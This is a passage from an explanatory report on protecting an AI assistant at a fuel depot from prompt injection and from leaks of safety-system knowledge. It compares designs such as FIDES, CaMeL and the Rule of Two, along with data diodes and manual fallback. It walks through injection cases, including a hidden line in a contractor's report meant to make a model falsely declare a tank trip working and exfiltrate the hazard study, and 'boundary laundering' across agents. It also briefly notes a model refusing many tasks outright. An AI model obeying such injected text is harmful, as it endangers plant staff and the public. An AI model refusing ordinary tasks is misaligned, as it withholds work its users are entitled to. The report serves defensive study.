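| Ordinary agent | 152 | 84% |
| Ordinary agent with the rules enforced | 0 | 42% |
| FIDES without the rules | 21 | 61% |
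| FIDES with the rules enforced | 0 | 50% |

The rules stopped the attacks, and the variables recovered some of the usefulness that the rules had cost. A stronger model, o1, recovered more.

The zeros are partly due to how the researchers set the labels. They marked a data field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. Plant staff would have no such list and would have to judge which fields an outsider could write to. They would also have to mark the plant's approved procedures as trusted, since much plant work involves opening a file and following the instructions in it. Many of the banking tasks failed because they required the agent to do this.

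FIDES blocks direct flows of data, but people can still draw conclusions from what the assistant does. If the assistant orders a part only when a sensor has failed, the supplier learns of the failure from the order. The rules also don't ensure that a summary is true. Costa and colleagues note that a planted instruction could still make the second model return an empty summary.

### Fewer approvals

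Comparing protected and unprotected agents by task completion may be unfair to the protected ones. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) accept that designs such as CaMeL and FIDES had cut task completion by up to 30%. But they point out that companies usually require an unprotected agent to ask a person before each consequential action, and that the benchmarks had not counted those interruptions.

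Their own agent, PRUDENTIA, builds on FIDES. It gives the planning model the rules, so the model can look for a plan that follows them. It can also ask the user to vouch for a document. If a harmless email lists ten tasks, the user can approve the email once instead of each task separately.

With the o4-mini model, PRUDENTIA completed 73% of the AgentDojo tasks and needed about 19 approvals in total for those it completed, while FIDES completed 76% and needed about 37. With a similar model, o3-mini, and no approvals allowed, PRUDENTIA completed 59%, FIDES 50% and an ordinary agent 24%.

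Fewer approval requests should help, because people who see too many start approving them without reading. But one careless approval now does more harm, because an engineer who vouches for a poisoned report lets it influence everything the assistant does next. The researchers assumed that a person would notice and stop an injected action. That assumption is optimistic, given how few developers refused the dangerous command in the study Anthropic cited.

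Other successors track data more finely. The 2026 survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* covers Agent-Sentry, which checks whether an untrusted source influenced the details of a sensitive tool call, such as the recipient of a message.

### The Rule of Two

A site that can't build any of this can still choose which abilities to combine. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) advises that, until models can reliably refuse injected instructions, an agent should have at most two of these properties in one session:

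- it processes untrustworthy inputs
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- it can change something or communicate externally

An agent that needs all three should be supervised, for example by a person who approves its actions. The rule resembles Willison's three conditions, but its last property also covers changes, such as an edit to a bypass record.

The depot has three ways to comply. The assistant could read contractors' reports and trip points but be unable to send or change anything. It could read the reports and search the web but have no access to plant records. Or it could have access to plant records and edit work orders, as long as it never received text from outsiders. The third option is the hardest to maintain, because a colleague's report may contain paragraphs copied from a contractor.

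Meta also allows an agent to make a one-way switch between properties partway through a session. The depot's assistant could look up a manufacturer's fault notice, then lose its web access before opening the depot's private records. Searching first also prevents the assistant from including anything from those records in its search.

The rule has limits, most of which Meta states. It does not address ordinary model errors or excessive permissions, and a user may confirm a warning without reading it. It suits background jobs badly because nobody is there to approve actions. Meta also counts misinformation in an agent's answer among the "lower consequence outcomes" of an injection. That may be reasonable for a travel assistant, but at the depot a read-only assistant would comply with the rule and could still wrongly tell an operator that Tank 1's trip was working during bypass 14.

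### Separate assistants for separate zones

Operators often divide plant networks into zones, which are groups of equipment with limited connections between them, so that an intruder in one cannot easily reach the next. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) recommends zones in its January 2026 guidance on connecting operational technology (OT). It also recommends separation of duties, under which no single person or system has complete control over a critical function.

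The depot could divide its assistants in the same way, with one for the tanks, one for the pumping station and one for suppliers' documents. An instruction injected into a manual would then reach an assistant that has no access to the trip points and so can't reveal them.

Dividing knowledge between assistants makes some faults much harder to find. Suppose one power supply feeds both the transfer pump's controller and the logic that closes Tank 1's inlet valve. When the supply dips, the valve closes and the pump stops. The tank assistant finds a trip without a high level, and the pump assistant finds a stop with no recorded cause. Neither has the drawing that shows the connection. HSE lists shared power among the causes of two layers of protection failing together, so the division hides a kind of fault that operators badly need to find. GE Vernova's assistant has seven controllers in one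 graph and can follow a signal from one to another.

Letting the assistants ask each other for help can undo the separation. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) connected three agents, each protected by CaMeL. One read a database in which the researchers had planted an instruction. A coordinating agent had the result summarised and included the summary in its request to a third agent, which could send messages. The third agent's planning model treated the whole request as coming from its user and sent the data to an outside address, although each agent had followed its own plan exactly.

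The researchers call this boundary laundering, because text that one agent handles as untrusted becomes trusted when it passes to the next. They also prove that for any group of such agents that can read at least one untrusted source and take ordinary user requests, some request will lead one agent to fetch the untrusted text and another to receive it as an instruction.

Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, sets up two channels between agents. One carries the instruction, which may not depend on anything a tool returned. The other carries tagged data, which the receiving agent's planning model never reads. The tank assistant could then ask the pump assistant to check an item's power supply, sending the item's name as data.

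Peters-Gill and colleagues tested this on a version of AgentDojo with several agents, using 949 attack cases for each of five models. On average, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent had its own CaMeL, and none with multi-CaMeL. But most of the improvement came from two older models. Without any protection, no attacks succeeded against GPT-5.5 and only 1.5% succeeded against Claude Fable 5, perhaps partly because that model refused many tasks outright. The attacks were fixed in advance, and the researchers warn that attackers who adapt have had some success against every leading model. Even against the same attacks, zero successes in 949 cases is consistent with a true success rate of up to 0.4%.

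They also measured usefulness on AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks such as identifying which sensors could help detect an overheating compressor in a chiller. Giving each agent its own CaMeL lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2 points. For the two strongest models, the first drop was 13.4 points and the second was 0.85, so the loss of usefulness seems to shrink as models improve.

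Some of the maintenance tasks went wrong when an agent that lacked data for the requested equipment or dates returned data for something similar, and the coordinating agent, whose plan was already fixed, carried on anyway. At the depot, the same error could produce an answer about Tank 1 based on Tank 2's bypass records. Any answer that crosses zones should therefore include the name of the equipment and the time it refers to, and ordinary code should check both against the question.

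### Small, fixed questions

The depot could also limit how much information an answer can carry. FIDES lets the planning model restrict the second model's answer about a document to yes or no, or to a choice from a fixed list. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information and a choice among *k* options carries at most log₂ *k* bits, but a free-text answer has no such limit.

But a series of yes-or-no answers can still reveal a specific value. Eight answers can distinguish 2⁸ = 256 possibilities, and a trip point on a 20-metre tank, stated to the nearest ten centimetres, has only 201 possible values. A user who could ask the tank assistant any yes-or-no question could find the trip point in about eight questions.

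Allowing only a fixed set of questions, as well as fixed answers, works better. The answer to "May anyone fill Tank 1 now?" reveals nothing about the trip point, however often someone asks. But someone who asked every hour for a year would learn how often filling is forbidden and for how long, and could infer a good deal about repairs. To guard against such slow collection, the depot would have to limit how often each account can ask and monitor the totals over months. It would also lose the open-ended questions that make an assistant worth having when something unexpected happens.

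Short answers also limit what an untrusted document can do to the assistant. Costa and colleagues suggest that a policy might let an agent act on a yes or no taken from an untrusted email, because one bit is unlikely to carry an injected instruction. Their AgentDojo tests did not include such answers, so they did not measure how well this works. In a plant, a one-bit answer can still be dangerous if it is wrong. A false yes to "Has the contractor finished the repair?" could start a delivery into a tank with no working trip. The assistant should therefore take facts about protections from the bypass record or the equipment, never from a supplier's document.

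### One-way links

The controls so far are all software, which someone can misconfigure, but the network can enforce some of the same separation. Under the NCSC's guidance, a plant should push its data outwards by sending a copy of its historian to a buffer zone between the plant and the office, where office systems can query it. A supplier who needs to reach the equipment goes through a gateway in the buffer zone. The plant should open that gateway only when necessary, so that nobody outside has a standing connection inwards.

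A data diode is a hardware link that can physically carry data only one way, so a wrong setting cannot reverse the flow. The NCSC warns that a diode controls only the direction of the data and does not make the data safe to open. The NCSC also advises against managing a two-way exchange with a pair of diodes pointing opposite ways and software between them.

A data diode that only lets data out of the plant protects the controllers but not the map of the safety systems, because the records that pass through it end up on a business network.

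To protect the map, the depot could give the assistant its own small network, with diodes that let data in but not out. One would bring in readings and bypass records from the plant, and another would bring in suppliers' documents from the office. The NCSC suggests a similar use of diodes to feed hard-to-inspect data into an isolated monitoring network. The depot's network would leak no more than a fully isolated one, but the assistant would still get current records. Staff would have to walk to a terminal to use the assistant, the supplier could not repair it remotely, and a small depot might find the equipment hard to justify.

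Fixing a link's direction in hardware also helps in an emergency. The NCSC wants every site to have a tested plan for cutting its connections, and notes that such a link may be able to stay up when the others are cut. If the contractor reported a break-in, the depot could cut the documents link and leave the plant link running, so the assistant would still have current bypass records.

### One report, several barriers

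Suppose the depot has built most of this. The assistant runs on its own network behind diodes that only let data in, plans before it reads, and labels its data. At noon on Tuesday, the contractor's service report arrives by email with a hidden line meant to make a model announce that Tank 1's trip is back in service and send out the hazard study.

Code at the edge of the office network checks that the file has the expected format. The check would catch a damaged or disguised file, but the hidden line passes because it is ordinary text in the remarks field. The report crosses the diode, and the software labels it as untrusted.

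An operator asks whether the two o'clock delivery can start. The planning model writes a program that fetches the schedule and the bypass records and runs the rule-checking program. Neither program uses the report, so the hidden line has no effect, and the operator is told that filling has to wait until four.

An engineer then asks for a summary of the report, and the second model reads the hidden line. The leak fails because the model has no access to the hazard study and, with no tools and no network route out, couldn't send it anywhere anyway. But the summary may well include the false statement that the trip is back in service. The software can only mark that statement as a supplier's text and show bypass record 14 beside it.

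If the engineer asks the assistant to close the bypass based on the summary, the rule against acting on untrusted text blocks the change, and someone has to test the sensor. No barrier takes effect if an operator reads the summary and ignores the record next to it.

### Costs and tests

| Design | What it stops | What it leaves open | What it costs | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | Injected text adding steps to a plan | False summaries, text passed to another assistant | Speed, and tasks where each step depends on the last | Attacks on office tasks, usefulness also on industrial maintenance tasks |
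| Multi-CaMeL | One assistant's data becoming another's instructions | False data, answers about the wrong equipment | Slightly more than CaMeL | As for CaMeL |
| CaMeLoT | Plans with missing or misplaced steps | Facts known only while the plan runs | Some safe plans blocked | Office tasks, a simulated security centre |
| FIDES and PRUDENTIA | Actions based on untrusted text, messages to the wrong readers | False summaries, wrong labels, careless approvals | Fewer tasks completed, or more approvals | Office tasks, and simulated websites for PRUDENTIA |
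| Rule of Two | An injection that needs all three properties | False answers, the model's own mistakes | One ability, or the freedom to act alone | Meta gives no test results |
| Separate assistants by zone | One injection reaching the whole map | Leaks within a zone | Faults that cross zones are harder to trace | Separate agents on office and maintenance tasks, but not plant zones |
| Small, fixed questions | Long passages leaving in one answer | Slow collection, a false yes | Open-ended questions | Not part of the FIDES tests |
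| Inward diodes | Data returning over the network | Injected text arriving, people carrying answers out | Remote support, live web searches | The NCSC gives no failure rates |

The closest thing to an industrial test is AssetOpsBench, which measured how many maintenance tasks agents completed but did not test them against attacks. The attack results come from simulated office software and websites. Plant operators could reasonably expect the fixed rules to work in a plant too, because the rules don't depend on what the text is about. The completion rates are a weaker guide to how well a plant assistant would perform, because much of its value lies in tracing faults where nobody can plan the next step in advance.

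## What limits the harm once the knowledge has leaked

Suppose the depot discovers that somebody has copied everything its assistant could retrieve about Tank 1. Staff can replace any leaked passwords within hours, but parts of the stolen map may stay accurate for decades. The depot has to determine what it can still change and which of its protections work against someone who has read the map.

### What the depot can change

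| When it can change | What the map contains | What the depot can do |
|---|---|---|
| Within hours or days | Logins and keys, the delivery schedule, bypass 14, faults that staff can repair from stock | Replace the credentials, postpone deliveries, finish the repair and end the bypass |
| At a planned shutdown | The trip point and its logic, the type and position of the sensor, shared power supplies | Review the change, make it and test the result |
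| Not during the life of the tank | Its height and diameter, the site layout, the main pipe routes | Rely on protections that need no secrecy |

Typing in a new trip point takes a minute, but a change to a safety function needs a review beforehand and a proof test afterwards, so the trip point does not belong in the first row. The second edition of IEC 61511, the international standard behind BS EN 61511, added a requirement to manage such changes.

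A new trip point would also be easy to guess, because it has to lie between the alarm at 19.4 metres and the overfill level at 20.0, which leaves five possible values to the nearest ten centimetres. A better reason to move it is to gain time. A trip at 19.6 metres would double the safety margin to ten minutes, but it would cut the operator's time to respond to the alarm from ten minutes to five. Filling at half the rate would double both times without changing the equipment, and the depot could start the same day if the pipeline company agreed.

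Repairs are the most useful quick response. A stolen note about a faulty sensor is out of date once the sensor works, so the depot should start with the faults that the stolen records describe.

Replacing the whole control system to make the map obsolete would take much longer. Hinton (2026), in *Could The Plant Run By Hand After A Cyberattack?*, reports on a survey of 696 industrial security professionals by the SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training company. In the survey, 42% said moving to another automation vendor would take one to three years, and 28% said three to five.

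An intruder who could copy the records may also have altered them. The NCSC's *Creating and maintaining a definitive view of your Operational Technology (OT) Architecture* warns that an engineer who works from an altered design might set up equipment wrongly. It recommends digital signatures to reveal tampering and version control to restore the correct record. At the depot, someone should compare the drawings with the equipment before anyone uses them for a repair.

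The centre also warns that attackers with deep knowledge of a plant may target equipment that is hard to replace so that the disruption lasts longer. The depot can prepare by keeping spares or agreeing delivery times with its suppliers.

### Protections that do not depend on secrecy

According to the introduction to IEC 61511, an inherently safe process is usually the best way to achieve safety. If the pipeline company never sent more petrol than Tank 1 had room for, the tank could not overflow even if every gauge and valve at the depot failed. That would depend on the company's meter and on the depot correctly telling the company how much room the tank had.

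Where a hazard remains, the standard allows for protective systems based on mechanical, hydraulic and other technologies as well as electronics. A relief valve or a bund has no login to steal or software to change remotely, but it still needs inspection and a fence around the site.

The electronic trip needs to be separate from the control network. An intruder who took over the depot's normal controls could keep petrol flowing, but a separate trip would still close the inlet valve at 19.8 metres, even if the intruder knew that figure from the map.

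The trip also has to work when it is needed, and HSE lists periodic testing among the practices its inspectors look for. Suppose Tank 1's trip develops a hidden fault about once in 20 years and the depot tests it every four years. A fault occurs in about one interval in five and lasts for half the interval on average, so the trip is out of action about 10% of the time. Yearly tests would cut that to 2.5%. The depot could start them soon after a leak, and they would help whatever the thief had read.

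That calculation covers only faults that arise by chance. Cusimano and Gale (2018), in *Addressing the Security Requirements in Functional Safety Standard IEC 61511-1:2016*, explain that safety assessments historically left out sabotage and hacking, so a good safety rating does not make a system immune to either. The 2016 edition therefore requires a security risk assessment of the safety system and every device connected to it. The site must describe the threats, vulnerabilities, possible consequences and their likelihood, then decide what further protection it needs. The standard also requires the safety system's design to be resilient enough against those risks. If the depot connected its assistant to the safety controller, even just to read from it, the assessment would have to cover the assistant.

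Cusimano and Gale, who worked for an engineering company with an industrial cybersecurity practice, suggest starting from the site's hazard study. The team picks a consequence the safety system is meant to prevent, then identifies the threats that could cause it. They consider interviews and questionnaires inadequate unless someone also checks the actual connections on site. They also note that no database of cyberattack frequencies exists, so teams mostly rank the threats against each other. The depot therefore has no sound way to add deliberate attacks to its estimate of one overflow in 1,100 years.

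After the leak, the depot should repeat the assessment, assuming the intruder has the whole map. Any protection that fails under that assumption was relying on secrecy. The assessment will list the safety system's weaknesses, so the depot should store it with the HAZOP reports and not give it to the assistant.

Separation is far from universal in plant networks. *Only 13% of OT Network Segments Are Fully Isolated* (Kovacs, 2026) reports an analysis by the security company Forescout, which found that OT devices often share network segments with other business equipment. The 13% figure covers OT networks in general. Safety controllers usually have few connections, so they may well be better isolated.

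John Strand, who owns a security company, points out in The IT Nerd (2026), *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure*, that operators cannot isolate some old systems without serious operational problems. Sites with such systems have more reason to invest in physical devices and frequent tests.

Local authorisation protects the trip's settings. The controller accepts a change only if an authorised person beside it permits the change, for instance with a physical key, so a password stolen from the office is not enough. Staff have to remove the key afterwards, and a second engineer should compare the new logic with the approved version. HSE's advice on managing change also includes controlling access to software functions.

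### Keeping safety decisions away from the model

In December 2025, CISA and its partners advised that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology. Their main reasons were that AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently and that it can invent data that misleads operators. They also see a greater risk of cascading failures when automated actions depend closely on one another.

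The advice is voluntary, and this sentence gives language models as its example. The same guidance lists small predictive models inside controllers as a possible use of AI, for tasks such as maintaining a known safe state.

A site that follows the advice also limits what an attacker gains from a compromised assistant. Suppose a false answer leads to a delivery that nobody stops at 19.2 metres. On an ordinary day, the operator fails to deal with the alarm one time in ten, and a poor trip fails one time in ten. If those failures are independent, about one such delivery in 100 ends in an overflow. If the assistant instead handled the alarm and decided when to close the valve, the same false information could defeat both protections, and most such deliveries might end in an overflow.

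Models may have improved enough since December 2025 that a good one now misreads a bypass record less often than a tired operator does, at least when the questions are honest. But an error rate measured on honest questions is a poor guide to how the model performs when an attacker can choose some of the text it receives. The trip can't be manipulated this way because it takes no text and only compares one reading with one number.

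Read-only access prevents another kind of damage, because a compromised assistant cannot change a trip point if it cannot write to the control system. The maintenance tool in the agencies' monitoring example has read-only access.

However, an operator who starts a delivery only because a read-only assistant says it is safe has let the assistant make a safety decision. The depot's filling procedure could address this by requiring the operator to check the bypass record and the control-room indicator, whatever the assistant says.

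### Bypasses and shared parts

While bypass 14 is active on Tuesday, the trip cannot act, so about one uncontrolled delivery in ten would end in an overflow, instead of the estimated one in 100.

Twelve eight-hour bypasses a year would put the trip out of service for 96 hours, or about 1.1% of the year. Adding the 2.5% for hidden faults gives 3.6%. This average is useful only if bypasses and dangerous conditions coincide by chance, which nobody can assume once current bypass records have leaked. The rule that nobody fills Tank 1 during a bypass protects the depot much better than keeping the bypass short, because the leaked record is of little use when no petrol is flowing. A padlocked manual valve on the inlet would enforce the rule without relying on software.

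Shared parts weaken independence for longer. Suppose the depot adds a second trip, and each trip is out of action 2.5% of the time. If their faults are independent, both are out of action at once about 0.06% of the time, or on one demand in 1,600. If a tenth of each trip's faults come from a power supply that serves both, the figure rises to about 0.3%, or one in 330. The second trip is still worth having, but the depot should give it a separate supply at the next planned shutdown. IEC 61511 has a section on preventing such common-cause and dependent failures.

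A login can also be a shared part, and separate controllers give much less protection if the same account can change both. *OT Incidents Hit a Third of Industrial Organizations, SANS Finds* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the compromise of credentials shared between office IT and OT was one of the two most common incident types in the SANS survey, at 31%.

Separate checks may come to depend on the same assistant without anyone planning it. Suppose an operator asks the assistant whether a sensor repair is finished, and the engineer who has to confirm the repair asks it for the test procedure. One altered record could then mislead both of them, although the depot counts them as independent checks. The engineer should instead get the approved procedure from where it was originally stored.

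### Running the plant by hand

If the depot has to cut its networks after a leak, or stop the assistant as part of its incident plan, staff may have to run the site by hand. In the SANS survey, only 15% of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operations beyond 48 hours. According to The IT Nerd, the OT Cyber Coalition, an industry group, cites this figure in *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, its November 2026 report on how well US infrastructure could cope with AI-enabled attacks.

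According to *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (Zorz, 2026), SANS asked whether critical processes could sustain safe production in manual mode, without central control, for more than 48 hours. Of the respondents, 34% said they were partially capable and 40% did not know.

It is unclear how many of the 696 respondents would run the manual controls. Zorz says they would, but Hinton calls them industrial security professionals, and Muncaster says they work in IT and security. If most of them work in security, some of the 40% may not know what the operators can do. Seven vendors sponsored the survey, and several of them sell tools for monitoring industrial networks. The 15% figure is good evidence that few security staff feel sure of their fallback, but weaker evidence of how many plants could operate manually.

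Security executives were much more confident. In a separate, smaller survey, all of them expected production to continue if the company's office IT were fully compromised, and 62% expected to rely on manual controls for a time. SANS asked them a different question and did not publish how many answered, so the results are not directly comparable. In 2023, SANS found that 56% of organisations had a documented plan that they had exercised for running in a reduced or manual capacity. That result is also hard to compare, because a site could have such a plan and still be unable to follow it for two days.

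The survey covered continued production, which is a harder standard to meet than safety. The depot can stop its deliveries and wait, though some customers will be angry. A plant that cannot run by hand for 48 hours may still be safe if it can shut down and stay shut down. Manual operation matters more where people depend on the output, as they do at a power station.

Manual operation can also be more dangerous than a shutdown. At the fuel terminal in Puerto Rico, operators had worked out tank levels by hand for decades before the overflow. At the depot's full filling rate, petrol takes 20 minutes to rise from the normal fill level to the top of Tank 1, so someone who measured the level every half hour could miss the whole rise. At a quarter of that rate, the rise would take 80 minutes. The depot's manual procedure should therefore set a slower filling rate, and the trip should stay in service.

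CISA and its partners warn that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails. They suggest training staff to check AI output against other evidence, such as a separate temperature sensor or their own senses. They also want sites to decide in advance when to go back to non-AI systems.

Few organisations seem to practise regularly, though. According to Hinton, 29% of respondents' organisations test their resilience plans at least once a year and 16% have never formally tested them. Executives said that plant managers and frontline operators have to attend only 58% of exercises. SANS recommends a yearly test that includes the operators who would run the plant by hand.

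Those operators would also need information they may usually get from the assistant. The NCSC advises sites to consider how they would reach their records in different kinds of incident, and to keep backups that ransomware cannot destroy. The depot could print its shutdown procedure and the tables that convert a measured level into a volume, and keep them in the control room. A stolen printout would reveal little that makes an attack easier.

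The NCSC wants owners to ask whether any new connection will create a dependence on outside services that makes the system harder to isolate in an incident. The depot could test this by turning the assistant off for one shift and noting which jobs stop.
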